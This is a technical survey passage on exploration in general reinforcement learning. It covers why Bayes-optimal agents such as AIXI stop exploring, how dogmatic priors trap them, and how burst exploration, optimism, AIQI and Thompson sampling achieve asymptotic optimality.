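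Suppose the agent starts infinitely many expeditions in μ. When an expedition starts at step t, the agent's true value is at most 1/t, which tends to zero. By on-policy value convergence, the value it expects at those steps also tends to zero. But the posterior weight of a deterministic true environment never falls below its prior weight w(μ), and the agent could always choose the safe action, which is worth 1/2 in μ. The value it expects is therefore always at least w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent starts only finitely many expeditions.

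The earlier bound on exploration failures also limits the number of expeditions. If w(μ) = 1/8, the agent always expects a value of at least 1/16. From step 32 onwards, rewards after the expedition can contribute at most 1/32 to that value, so the mixture must give a probability of at least 1/32 to some reward during the expedition. With p = 1/32, the bound allows at most 65 expeditions from step 32 onwards.

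The second half of the proof changes the environment after the agent has stopped exploring. Let t₀ be a step after the last expedition ends. The environment ν is identical to μ before t₀, but from t₀ onwards the exploratory action always gives a reward of 1. The agent has the same history in ν as in μ, so it keeps choosing the safe action and earning 1/2, while the optimal value is 1. A program for ν only needs to contain t₀, so ν is computable and belongs to the class.

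The agent never rules out ν, because the safe action has the same result in both environments. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually finds its current strategy good enough that it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

### The value of one more try

Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a simpler example, in which exploring forgoes a single step's reward. It resembles the earlier environments in which a better path may open at an unknown step. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment ν_i, action 1 gives 0 before step i and 1 from then on, and in ν_∞ it always gives 0. The prior weight is 1/2 for ν_∞ and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) for ν_i, with steps and environments numbered from 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

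An agent that never tries action 1 has value 0.5. Suppose instead that it tries action 1 at step 0, continues if it gets a reward and otherwise returns to action 0 forever. Action 1 pays immediately with probability 1/4, so the value of this plan is

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875

A Bayes-optimal agent therefore has to explore early in its life. But suppose it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every ν_i with i ≤ 100 and leaves the later ones with a total posterior weight of only 1/103. Even if one assumes that action 1 would pay on the next try in all of those environments, another try is worth at most

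102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103 · 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than the 0.5 from action 0, so the agent never tries again. If the true environment is ν_1000, it misses half the available reward at every step from 1,000 onwards. By the same calculation, any failure at step 9 or later ends exploration, because the remaining environments then have a total weight of at most 1/12.

A growing horizon can keep the agent exploring. With γ_t = 1/t², the reward at step 300 carries less than 1/300, or 0.33%, of the remaining discount weight. After a failure at step 100, the posterior probability that action 1 has begun to yield a reward by step 300 is about 0.64%. A successful try would raise every later reward by 1/2, while a failed one would lower the reward by 1/2 at a single step, so trying again at step 300 is better than never trying again. The same comparison holds after every later failure, so this agent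 never stops exploring for good. In Orseau's environment a growing horizon does not help, because the expeditions get longer along with it.

### A prior that prevents exploration

Orseau's theorem holds for every prior, but the environment in the proof depends on when the agent stops exploring. Other failures come from the prior itself and can affect the agent in almost any environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for every computable policy π there is a prior, called the dogmatic prior, that makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected value stays above a chosen threshold ε.

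The construction adds one environment to the usual mixture ξ. This environment behaves exactly like ξ as long as every action agrees with π. After the first action that departs from π, every reward is 0, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture gives weight 1/2 to the added environment and ε/2 to ξ. The weights add to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior allows. Every computable environment keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its original weight, so the agent still has a grain of truth.

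While the agent follows π, the added environment and ξ predict the same percepts, so their posterior weights never change. For ε = 0.01, the added environment keeps a weight of 99% and ξ keeps 1%. An action that departs from π can bring later rewards only under ξ, so it is worth less than 0.01. Following π is worth as much in the new mixture as under ξ. If that value is more than 0.01, following π is the only optimal choice.

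For example, suppose arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward with probability 1/3, arm 2 always gives one, and π is the policy of always pulling arm 1. As long as its estimate of π's value stays above 0.01, the agent keeps pulling arm 1 and never tries arm 2, which would immediately refute the added environment. In another example, from Leike, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, a prior that is dogmatic about π keeps AIXI at that level, although random guessing would get half the bits right.

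Very low rewards can make the agent change its policy. In an online discussion of the result, one reader imagined an AIXI that constantly outputs "I am stupid". Giving it no reward would eventually lower the reward it expects enough to make another action worth the risk. But if ε were small enough, occasional accidental rewards could keep it on the same policy.

AIXI's prior weights depend on program lengths, which in turn depend on the programming language, or more precisely the universal Turing machine. The dogmatic prior corresponds to a language in which the added environment has a very short program. Programs translated from the original language need not be much longer. By Leike's bound, they need only 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01.

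When Solomonoff's mixture predicts a computable sequence, the choice of language changes the number of errors by at most a constant, because the predictor observes the next symbol whatever it predicted. By contrast, an agent that always follows policy π gets no evidence about what would happen if it departed from π. Leike and Hutter conclude that no comparable guarantee can hold for AIXI.

Their result also affects the intelligence measure proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. Under a different prior, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, and any computable policy's score can be arbitrarily close to the highest.

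### When Bayes-optimal agents do succeed

In smaller classes of environments, a Bayes-optimal agent can be asymptotically optimal. Hutter proves a sufficient condition for this, the self-optimizing theorem, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*. Leike notes that the theorem has caused much confusion because a later statement of it left unclear which policy generates the history.

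Let a policy π generate the history in the true environment μ. Suppose there are policies π_1, π_2, … such that, along this history, switching to π_t at step t is nearly optimal in every environment ν of the class. That is, for each ν, the difference between V*_ν and the value of π_t in ν tends to zero with μ^π-probability one. Then switching to the Bayes-optimal policy at step t is also nearly optimal in μ along this history, with the difference between V*_μ and that policy's value in μ tending to zero.

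Thorough exploration by π only shows that a Bayes-optimal agent would do well if it took over after π had collected the data. In the bandit with the safe arm, suppose π alternates between the two arms. A Bayes-optimal agent that takes over late can then learn from the record how often arm 2 gives a reward, and will almost certainly choose the better arm. But a Bayes-optimal agent that acts from the start may abandon arm 2 after two pulls without a reward. No policy can then be nearly optimal under both hypotheses, because with γ = 0.9, testing the arm again causes a substantial loss if the arm is bad. To show that a Bayes-optimal agent succeeds by itself, the condition has to hold along the agent's own history.

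The proof of the theorem is short. Write gap_ν(π) for the difference between the optimal value in ν and the value of π after the history h, and π_B for the Bayes-optimal policy. Then

w(μ | h) · gap_μ(π_B) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · gap_ν(π_B) ≤ Σ_ν w(ν | h) · gap_ν(π_t)

The first inequality holds because no gap is negative. The second holds because π_B maximizes the average value under the posterior, and so minimizes the average gap. The right-hand side tends to zero by assumption, and the posterior weight of μ almost surely stays above some positive number, so the gap in μ also tends to zero. For example, if the average gap of π_t is 0.001 and μ has posterior weight 0.1, the Bayes-optimal agent's gap in μ is at most 0.01.

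Hutter applies the theorem to countable classes of ergodic finite Markov decision processes, where ergodic means only that some policy visits every state infinitely often with probability one. The policy π_t ignores the past, acts at random for a while, estimates the transition probabilities and then follows the best policy for those estimates. The policy works after any history, including one that a Bayes-optimal agent has produced, because it can reach every state again.

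The random phase must be long enough to give good estimates, whose error shrinks like one over the square root of the phase's length, but short enough to take up little of the remaining discount weight. Both are possible if the effective horizon grows without bound. With γ_t = 1/t², a random phase of 1,000 steps takes up about half of the remaining weight if it starts at step 1,000, but only 0.1% if it starts at step one million. The phase can therefore get longer over time while its share of the remaining weight tends to zero.

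With geometric discounting, a random phase of fixed length takes the same share of the remaining weight whenever it starts. For γ = 0.9, a phase of 44 steps takes 99%. The bandit with the safe arm has only one state, so it is an ergodic Markov decision process. With this discounting, the agent still abandons a good arm 2 with probability 1/4. With γ_t = 1/t², the same agent would eventually return to arm 2, because a test of fixed length takes a smaller share of the remaining value the later it starts.

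For the class of all computable environments, the condition fails even with a growing horizon. Along the agent's history in Orseau's environment μ, a policy that is nearly optimal in μ must almost always avoid the exploratory action, since an expedition takes nearly a whole effective horizon. But to be nearly optimal in ν after t₀, the policy would have to take that action almost immediately. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so no policy can do both.

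The agent's prior also matters. Hutter's result requires a mixture that contains only ergodic processes. AIXI's mixture contains many other environments, so the result doesn't imply that AIXI succeeds whenever the true environment is an ergodic Markov decision process. Leike points out that with a dogmatic prior, AIXI can get stuck in any loop with positive expected reward in such a process.

### Whether stopping is a mistake

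Hutter wrote in his 2005 book that he expected AIXI to be "universally optimal". Leike replies that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain". AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. AIXI also achieves the maximum average value, but that average depends on the choice of prior. The remaining criterion is asymptotic optimality, which AIXI does not achieve. On this view, AIXI falls short because it maximizes expected reward without any further incentive to explore. Agents that add exploration, such as the one Cohen and colleagues presented in 2019, can do better by this standard.

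Another response is to blame the prior. Leike suggests that the dogmatic prior's language should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. One could also require that short programs translate between the chosen language and a reference language, but then the reference language needs a justification. In the online discussion, some readers expected an ordinary programming language to be safe as long as nobody designed it to cause the problem, but had no proof.

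A better prior would prevent an agent from following an absurd policy forever, but it could not make the agent asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because Orseau's theorem covers every prior. One participant in the discussion proposed a learning phase instead, in which an operator overrides the agent's choices to make it try many different actions. An agent with a dogmatic prior would then learn that the threat it believed in was false. Another participant asked how the operator could know when the agent had explored enough. The agent might, for instance, believe that wonderful things would happen if someone blew up the sun, and no acceptable training could test that belief.

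Others see nothing wrong with stopping. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI may decide at some point that further exploration is not worth the risk, and consider this reasonable because an agent that explores forever may destroy itself. In their 2026 report, Genewein and colleagues restate the Bayesian position that AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, because actions that usefully reduce its uncertainty already have a high expected reward. Once AIXI is sufficiently certain about the environment, they write, it "naturally stops exploring".

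This description fits the agent that fails at step 100 and then gives ν_∞ a probability of 102/103. It fits the other examples less well. A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring while it is still quite uncertain, as in the bandit, where it stops while still giving arm 2 a 20% chance of being the better arm. With a dogmatic prior, the agent may never explore, and its near-certainty that other actions lead to hell comes entirely from the prior.

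The disagreement is largely about how to judge an agent. If the standard is average reward under the agent's prior, stopping cannot be a mistake, because any policy that explores more has at best the same average. The agent with the dogmatic prior also meets this standard, so it cannot be used to distinguish sensible caution from dogma. If the agent must instead eventually do well in every environment of the class, whatever its prior, it has to keep testing possibilities that it considers extremely unlikely.

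One participant in the online discussion illustrated the choice with two theories of physics that fit all observations so far. An experiment could tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is, and no minimum rate of exploration can settle that. In a later exchange about the 2020 paper, a reader asked why it didn't simply conclude that Bayes-optimal agents are preferable. A coauthor replied that little can be said in general about how much such an agent will explore or learn, because almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior.

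## Exploration by schedule, optimism and random actions

To do well in every environment in a large class, an agent needs a reason to explore besides its expected reward. It can explore on a schedule, act on the most favourable hypothesis it has not yet ruled out, or take some actions at random. With any of these methods, how long each exploration lasts matters as much as how often the agent explores.

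### Why single steps are not enough

Lattimore and Hutter use environments in which reward lies at the end of a path. The agent has two actions, up and down. In the environment μ, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0. The environment ν_k is identical to μ before step k. From step k onwards, an unbroken run of down permanently unlocks a reward of 1 for that action. The required run is the shortest that covers more than a quarter of the remaining discount weight, which is 3 steps for γ = 0.9 and 29 for γ = 0.99.

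With γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses down from step k onwards gets the rewards 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, which are worth 0.81, while choosing up forever is worth 0.5. But an agent that tries down for only one step at a time gets 0 on each try in both environments, so it learns nothing however often it tries. It has to choose down for three steps in a row, and it has to keep repeating this forever because k may be later than its last attempt.

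In other environments, the agent must follow a longer path to reach the reward. It only needs to consider paths up to the length of the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, exploring for 44 steps at a time is enough, while a smaller tolerance requires exploring for longer. Leike therefore recommends exploring for a whole effective horizon instead of using the usual ε-greedy method, which takes single random actions with a small probability.

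### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for every computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Orseau's theorem concerned Bayes-optimal agents, which stop exploring because they expect exploration to reduce their reward, whereas here the agent must stop exploring to meet the optimality criterion.

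If a deterministic policy π is strongly optimal, its value in μ must tend to 1/2. At the start of each full run of down, more than a quarter of the remaining weight falls on steps without reward, so π's value is at most 3/8. π can therefore complete only finitely many full runs. For any k later than the last one, π gets the same rewards in ν_k as in μ, so it takes the same actions, completes no run after k and never earns more than 1/2 per step. Always choosing down is worth at least 3/4 from any step after k, so π's value stays at least 1/4 below optimal. Since ν_k is computable and belongs to the class, this contradicts strong optimality.

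Kim and Lee cite the theorem as showing that, for any ε under 1/4, a deterministic policy cannot even keep its gap below ε. The proof above covers only tolerances under 1/8, because a policy that is allowed to lose 1/8 in μ can keep making full runs there.

### Horizons that grow in proportion to time

Weak optimality allows infinitely many suboptimal exploration runs, provided that they take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. With geometric discounting, the agent can easily meet this condition by making runs of a fixed length arbitrarily rare. If the horizon grows in proportion to time, the runs have to get longer too.

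Lattimore and Hutter use the discount γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), so the remaining weight at step t is 1/t, and half of it falls on steps t to 2t − 1. Let up give a reward of 1/2 and down a reward of 1/4, and suppose a deterministic policy chooses down from step t to step 2t for infinitely many t. During the first half of each run, more than a quarter of the remaining weight lies within the run, so the gap is more than 1/16. Those steps make up a quarter of all steps up to 2t, so the average gap exceeds 1/64 at the end of every run.

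A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs. As before, the proof then uses a second environment, where down gives a reward of 1 once the agent completes a full run from t to 2t after some late step k. The policy never completes one and never earns more than 1/2 per step, while always choosing down is eventually worth at least 5/8. The policy's average gap therefore cannot fall to zero, so no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly optimal for this discount. Lattimore and Hutter expect the same for other computable discounts whose horizon grows at least in proportion to time, but prove it only for this one.

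### No computable policy is weakly optimal

A third result holds for every discount function and applies to any deterministic policy that a program can compute. Another program can serve as the environment by computing the policy's action at each step, then giving a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The policy always earns 0 when it could have earned 1, so its gap is always 1.

Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal, but thought it unlikely. A small change to the environment appears to rule this out for any policy whose action probabilities a program can compute. With two actions, at least one has probability 1/2 or less. The environment can calculate the probabilities to within 1% and give a reward of 1 only for an action with probability at most 0.51. Random actions then keep the agent from losing everything,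 but its value never exceeds 0.51, while the optimal value is 1.

The environment in this argument is about as complex as the policy that fails in it. Lattimore and Hutter consider such an environment unusual, except where it contains another learning agent, which could lead to an arms race of ever more complex programs. The result also does not cover smaller classes. If a class contains only computable environments and a program can list them all, a program that uses random numbers can be weakly optimal in that class. One example is the class of finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

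### The burst-exploring agent

Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. It works from a list μ_1, μ_2, μ_3, … of these environments and does the following at each step t:

1. It finds the first environment on the list that fits the entire history.
2. With probability 1/t, it starts a burst of exploration that continues for another log t steps.
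3. During a burst, it chooses each action by a fair coin toss.
4. Otherwise, it takes the action that is optimal in the environment it found.

The agent moves down the list whenever a percept contradicts its current environment. It never moves past the true environment μ, so it changes its model only finitely often. The environment ν it settles on may not be μ, but nothing the agent ever sees contradicts it.

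The argument that acting on ν is good enough concerns bad steps, where ν's optimal policy does noticeably worse than the best policy in μ. While the agent follows ν's policy, it receives what ν predicts, so at a bad step ν must predict less reward than μ's best policy would earn. Following μ's best policy for one effective horizon would therefore produce a percept that contradicts ν.

If the average gap did not vanish, bad steps would keep making up more than some fixed share of the steps so far. The burst probabilities 1/t at the bad steps would then have an infinite sum, and the agent would start infinitely many bursts at bad steps. With two actions, a burst reproduces any given 44 actions with probability 2^−44, or about 1 in 18 trillion. Because this probability is constant, with probability one some burst would eventually reproduce the actions needed to refute ν. Since nothing ever refutes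 ν, its policy must be nearly optimal on average.

The bursts reduce total reward very little, because the agent spends only about 100 of its first million steps in them. But each burst that outlasts the horizon causes a large temporary gap. In the first environment above, coin tosses earn an average of 1/4 when 1/2 is available, so the gap returns to nearly 1/4 at the start of every long burst. The agent is therefore not strongly optimal.

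The bursts must also get longer, or the agent would miss longer paths. With natural logarithms, they reach 44 steps only around step 10^19, so the theorem gives no guarantee for any realistic lifetime.

Lattimore and Hutter note that a fixed sequence that passes every effective test of randomness can replace the agent's coin tosses, which makes the policy deterministic but incomputable. Finding the first consistent environment is also incomputable, because no program can list exactly the computable environments. Leike later constructed a weakly optimal agent that is limit-computable. Lattimore and Hutter expected their proof to extend to horizons that grow no faster than log t. They left the question open for growth rates between log t and t.

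### Acting on the most favourable hypothesis

The burst-exploring agent tests actions without regard to what it could gain from them. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) proposes an agent that explores only where more reward may be available. The agent starts with a finite class of deterministic environments. It picks the one with the highest attainable value among those that fit the history, and follows the best policy for that environment. When a percept contradicts the chosen environment, the agent discards that environment and picks again.

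Suppose up gives 1/2, and the class contains three environments. In the first, down always gives 1. In the second, down gives 1 from the third consecutive try onwards. In the third, which is the true one, down always gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the optimistic agent begins with the first environment and chooses down. The reward of 0 rules out that environment but fits the second, so the agent chooses down twice more. Two more zeros rule out the second environment, and the agent chooses up from then on. Exploring the whole path has lost it a total of 1.5 in reward. Its choices don't depend on prior weights, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent that gave the true environment 99.99% of the prior weight would never have tried down.

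Sunehag and Hutter prove that, for every finite class of deterministic environments that contains the true one, the agent becomes exactly optimal after finitely many steps. Because the class is finite, only finitely many contradictions can occur. After the last one, the agent receives all the reward that its chosen environment predicts. The true environment is never ruled out, so the predicted value is at least as high as the true optimal value. The agent therefore acts optimally even if its hypothesis is false.

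The proof also bounds the number of steps on which the gap exceeds ε. This can happen only within one effective horizon before a contradiction, because otherwise the agent collects nearly all of the value it predicted. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, each contradiction accounts for at most 44 such steps. Ten environments allow at most nine contradictions, so there are at most 396 such steps in total.

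This bound grows in proportion to the size of the class, which can be very large. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the bound by building environments from "laws", each of which predicts only some features of the next percept. Suppose each percept has 20 binary features whose values never change. About a million environments are then possible, and the first bound allows 46 million bad steps. But 40 laws, one for each value of each feature, describe all of these environments, and refuting one law eliminates half of those that remain. At most 20 laws can fail, so the bound falls to 880 steps.

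In the 2015 paper, they also object to phases of pure exploration like the bursts. If one option is sure to return between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3, testing the second is pointless, even though its return is more uncertain. An option that may return anything from 0.2 to 0.85 is worth trying because it might be the best. An optimistic agent therefore checks whether promising policies are as good as they seem. It may never find out how bad the others are, but it can still act optimally without identifying the environment.

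### Optimism in stochastic environments

Evidence may never strictly rule out a stochastic environment, so Sunehag and Hutter's agent discards an environment when its likelihood falls to a fraction z of the highest likelihood in the class. The agent also chooses the most promising hypothesis again at every step, because a hypothesis can stop being the most promising without failing this test.

In the bandit from the last section, the safe arm gives 1/2, and arm 2 gives a reward with probability 2/3 if it is good or 1/3 if it is bad. With z = 0.001, the agent keeps pulling arm 2 until the pulls without a reward outnumber those with one by ten. It gives up a good arm with probability about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 4 for the Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9. But it also pulls a bad arm about 30 times before giving it up, losing an average of 1/6 per pull.

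For a finite class of m environments and a discard threshold z, the probability that the agent ever discards the true environment is less than z(m − 1). This follows from the inequality that limits how strongly evidence can favour a false environment. If the agent keeps the true environment, all surviving environments make the same predictions about its own policy in the limit. The agent's value therefore approaches the value predicted by the most promising environment, and the gap from optimal value tends to zero. With 11 environments and z = 0.001, this guarantee holds with probability at least 99%, whereas strong optimality requires probability 1. A lower threshold raises the probability but makes the agent slower to discard overly optimistic environments.

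Some infinite classes reduce to finite ones. For example, for any chosen accuracy, a finite set of the Markov decision processes with a given number of states approximates all the others, and the agent can work with that set.

Optimism can also protect a Bayesian agent against a bad prior. The agent can use several mixtures instead of one and act on whichever gives the highest value estimate. Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent's gap tends to zero with probability one if there are finitely many mixtures, each dominates the true environment, and the highest estimate eventually stays at or above the true optimal value. For example, adding an ordinary mixture to a dogmatic one could get the agent to try the action that the dogmatic prior links with hell. Sunehag and Hutter suggest building the mixtures from several natural programming languages, though they admit that this only eases the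 problem of choosing a language.

### Infinite classes

With infinitely many environments, unrestricted optimism can leave the agent with no reward. In the earlier example from Cohen and colleagues, a second action starts to give reward at an unknown step or never does. After every failure, the action still gives a reward of 1 at the next step in some remaining environment, so the agent tries it again. If the action never gives reward, the agent chooses it forever and gets nothing.

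Sunehag and Hutter prevent this by giving the agent a finite working list of environments that grows over time. At some steps, the policy the agent is about to follow has different values in different environments on the list. The agent adds a new environment only while the number of such steps so far is below a budget N(t), which goes to infinity more slowly than t. It also never adds more than N(t) environments by step t. Every environment is eventually added, including the true one. Once the true environment is on the list, the agent can only make a mistake at steps where the values differ, and the share of such steps tends to zero.

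This gives weak optimality for countable classes of deterministic environments. Sunehag and Hutter state the theorem for agents that maximize only the next reward, and explain that a longer horizon adds a limited number of errors around each new environment. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that a deterministic agent of this kind cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

A slower-growing budget lowers the limit on mistakes but delays when environments join the list. With N(t) = √t, the hundredth environment joins no earlier than step 10,000. If it is the true one, mistakes after it joins account for at most 0.1% of the first million steps. With N(t) = log₂ t, the limit is about 20 mistakes in a million steps, but the hundredth environment can't join until around step 2^100.

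For countable classes of stochastic environments, Sunehag and Hutter show that the agent eventually adds every environment, provided that the true environment is absolutely continuous with respect to each one on the list. They do not establish weak optimality. There is no bound on how long a new environment's predictions may differ from those of the others before they merge.

### How random actions escape the impossibility proof

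The proof against deterministic policies relied on there being a time step after which the policy never completes another full run. A policy with random actions may have no such time step, even if its gap in μ vanishes.

When γ = 0.9, a full run takes three steps. Suppose that from step 3 onwards the agent chooses down with probability 1/ln t, independently at each step. Its gap in μ is at most half that probability, so the gap tends to zero. But the agent starts a full run at step t with probability about 1/(ln t)³, and these probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability one it completes infinitely many full runs. Around step one million, it chooses down about 7% of the time, its gap is at most 0.036, and about 1 step in 2,600 begins a full run. The same schedule produces infinitely many runs of any fixed length.

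This works because a policy's value averages over its future random choices. Once the burst-exploring agent starts a burst, it must finish it, so its value drops. The agent with independent choices will probably choose up at the next step, even after two downs in a row, so its value stays close to the optimum throughout the run.

The proof for growing horizons also fails if the agent can act randomly. With γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), suppose the agent starts choosing down at step 2^i, for each i, and at every later step s ends the run with probability (log₂ i)/s. The run lasts until step 2^(i+1) with probability about 1/i, so infinitely many runs last that long. Yet at every step the agent expects to spend only a share of order 1/log₂ i of the remaining weight on such runs, which tends to zero.

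These schedules provide enough exploration only for the particular environments in the proofs. An agent whose exploration probability falls to zero on a fixed schedule explores too little in some environments, as the earlier discussion of rare events showed. Inq, a strongly optimal agent that takes random actions, instead bases its exploration probability on expected information gain. Another option is to never lower the probability.

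### AIQI

AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", explores at a constant rate. Kim and Lee introduced it in February 2026 as the first model-free agent with an optimality proof for general environments. AIXI and the other agents above plan by predicting percepts. AIQI instead predicts only the value of each possible action, conventionally written Q, which is the return it will get if it takes that action and then follows its usual policy.

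At each step, AIQI estimates the value of every action. For each one, a Bayesian predictor gives probabilities for the possible returns over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. The action's estimated value is the probability-weighted average of these rounded returns. With probability 1 − τ, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise, it picks an action uniformly at random.

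The agent knows the return from step t only after it has seen the rewards of all H steps. AIQI therefore uses N predictors in rotation, where N is at least H. The first handles steps 1, N + 1, 2N + 1 and so on, and the second handles steps 2, N + 2, 2N + 2 and so on. By a predictor's next turn, the agent knows the return from its previous one.

Kim and Lee prove that, for every ε > 0, suitable parameters make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, that is, strongly optimal up to a fixed tolerance ε. The table lists their conditions and the resulting values for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

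| Parameter | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a random choice, τ | at most ε(1−γ)/10 | at most 0.001 |
| Number of return levels, M | at least 10/(ε(1−γ)) | at least 1,000 |
| Steps in each return, H | γ^H at most ε(1−γ)/10 | 66 |
| Number of predictors, N | at least H + log(ε/5)/log γ | at least 104 |

The proof starts from the merging of opinions, which makes the agent's predictions of returns along its own history converge to the truth. Every action always has probability at least τ divided by the number of actions, so by the earlier bound on errors about other actions, the agent's predictions for those actions and for plans of fixed length converge too. With two actions and τ = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of following a given 39-step plan is about 10^−129, so the proof gives no useful bound on how long learning takes.

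Accurate estimates ensure that the agent nearly always takes the best action, given how it will behave afterwards, but its whole policy may still not be optimal, since a better plan might require several changes at once. Kim and Lee therefore follow the best plan step by step. If the plan gained much over the agent's policy, a single change of action at some step within the horizon would bring a noticeable gain. Because the agent's estimates are also accurate along the plan, it would have made that change. The remaining gap comes from rewards beyond the plan, the rounding, the limited horizon, the prediction error and the random actions, each contributing at most ε/5.

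The main assumption is a grain of truth, meaning that each predictor's class must contain the true distribution of AIQI's returns. That distribution depends on AIQI's own future behaviour, and so on the predictors themselves. Kim and Lee meet this condition with the reflective oracles described earlier, which makes the agent incomputable. They also assume a bounded effective horizon, so the theorem covers geometric and faster discounting but not γ_t = 1/t².

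AIQI must also generate its own data. Kim and Lee prove that it can fail on another agent's data where AIXI would succeed, using a game like this one, which is played in repeated rounds. Opening with action 1 leads to a reward of 1 at the end of the round if every later action is also 1, and to nothing otherwise. Any other opening leads to a sure 0.2. Suppose AIQI learns from the record of an agent that completed the sequence in only 10% of the rounds it opened with action 1. AIQI then learns to expect 0.1 from that opening and prefers the sure 0.2, even though always choosing action 1 would earn 1 in every round.

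The same proof applies to Self-AIXI, the self-predicting agent described earlier. Self-AIXI is ε-optimal if it also acts at random at a constant rate and its classes contain the true environment and its own policy. This proof does not need the unproved condition on untaken actions that the original argument required.

The agent keeps losing reward to random actions, however much it has learned. With two actions and τ = 0.001, it takes the worse one at least once every 2,000 steps on average. If up gives 1/2 and down gives 0, it loses only 0.00025 per step this way. The loss is larger when mistakes have lasting effects. Suppose the right action gives 1, but each wrong one stops all reward for 44 steps. AIQI then gets no reward on about 2% of steps. With γ = 0.9, its gap is still only about 0.005, because the optimal policy would also earn nothing during a stoppage. A smaller τ reduces the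 loss but slows learning, and τ can never be zero, so the theorem never gives an ε of zero.

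## Thompson sampling

AIQI explores by taking uniformly random actions. An agent that uses Thompson sampling instead draws a random hypothesis from its posterior and acts on it. William Thompson proposed this method for bandits in 1933, and Leike and colleagues adapted it in 2016 to every countable class of environments that contains the true environment.

### The algorithm

The agent fixes a decreasing sequence of tolerances ε_t that tends to zero. It then repeats three steps:

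1. At the current step t, it draws an environment ρ with probability equal to its posterior weight w(ρ | h).
2. It follows ρ's optimal policy, π*_ρ, for one ε_t-effective horizon.
3. It updates the posterior on everything it has seen and returns to the first step.

With γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 1/t, the agent uses an environment drawn at step 100 for 44 steps and one drawn at step 1,000 for 66. The prior weights must add up to exactly 1. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the looser priors often used for AIXI may have weights that add up to less than 1, in which case the draw would sometimes fail to produce an environment.

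A Bayes-optimal agent finds the best policy for an average of the environments, whereas Thompson sampling averages the environments' optimal policies, as Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2017) put it in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*. The two can perform very differently. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bandits, each with 101 arms. Arm 1 always gives 0.95, one other arm, different in each bandit, gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever. Thompson sampling never pulls it, because arm 1 is not optimal in any of the bandits. It tries about 50 wrong arms on average before finding the best one. It follows each draw for 44 steps, so it spends nearly 2,200 steps without reward. Earning an extra 0.05 per step, it then needs about 41,000 steps to make up for the lost reward.

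The two agents can also be almost identical. Some classes contain their own mixture ξ. If ξ gets 99% of the prior weight, its posterior weight stays at 99%, so the Thompson sampling agent follows a Bayes-optimal policy for about 99% of its draws.

### How long to follow each draw

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun first suggested Thompson sampling for general environments in 2010. Their agent draws a new sample at every step. They proved that its action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy, but only for finite classes and under two strong assumptions about the posterior and the environments.

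Drawing a new environment at every step makes long explorations rare. Take the earlier environments in which up gives 1/2 and an unbroken run of down may unlock a reward of 1. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.1 to the environment where the run unlocks the reward. If it follows each draw for a whole horizon, it completes the run on one draw in ten. If it draws again at every step, it must draw that environment every time to complete the run, which has probability 10^−3 for the 3-step run at γ = 0.9 and 10^−29 for the 29-step run at γ = 0.99.

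These tiny chances still have an infinite sum if the horizon is bounded, because the required run length is then bounded too. If the horizon grows in proportion to time, the sum may be finite. For example, if the run has to last from step t to step 2t, its chance is 10^−(t+1), and the chances from step 20 onwards add up to about 10^−21. An agent that has not found the reward by step 20 will almost certainly never find it. An agent that follows each draw for an effective horizon still has a chance of 0.1 per draw, because it follows each draw for longer as the horizon grows.

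### What each draw teaches

Leike explains why the method works by sorting the environments into three kinds. In the first, the optimal policy is close to optimal in μ. In the second, the optimal value is higher than in μ, and in the third it is lower. A three-armed bandit with fixed rewards shows what happens when the agent samples each kind.

| Environment drawn | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | What the agent does and learns |
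|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true one | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Pulls arm 2, gets 0.75 and rules out the gloomy environment |
| Too hopeful | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Pulls arm 3, gets 0 and rules out the hopeful environment |
| Too gloomy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | Pulls arm 1, gets 0.5 and learns nothing |

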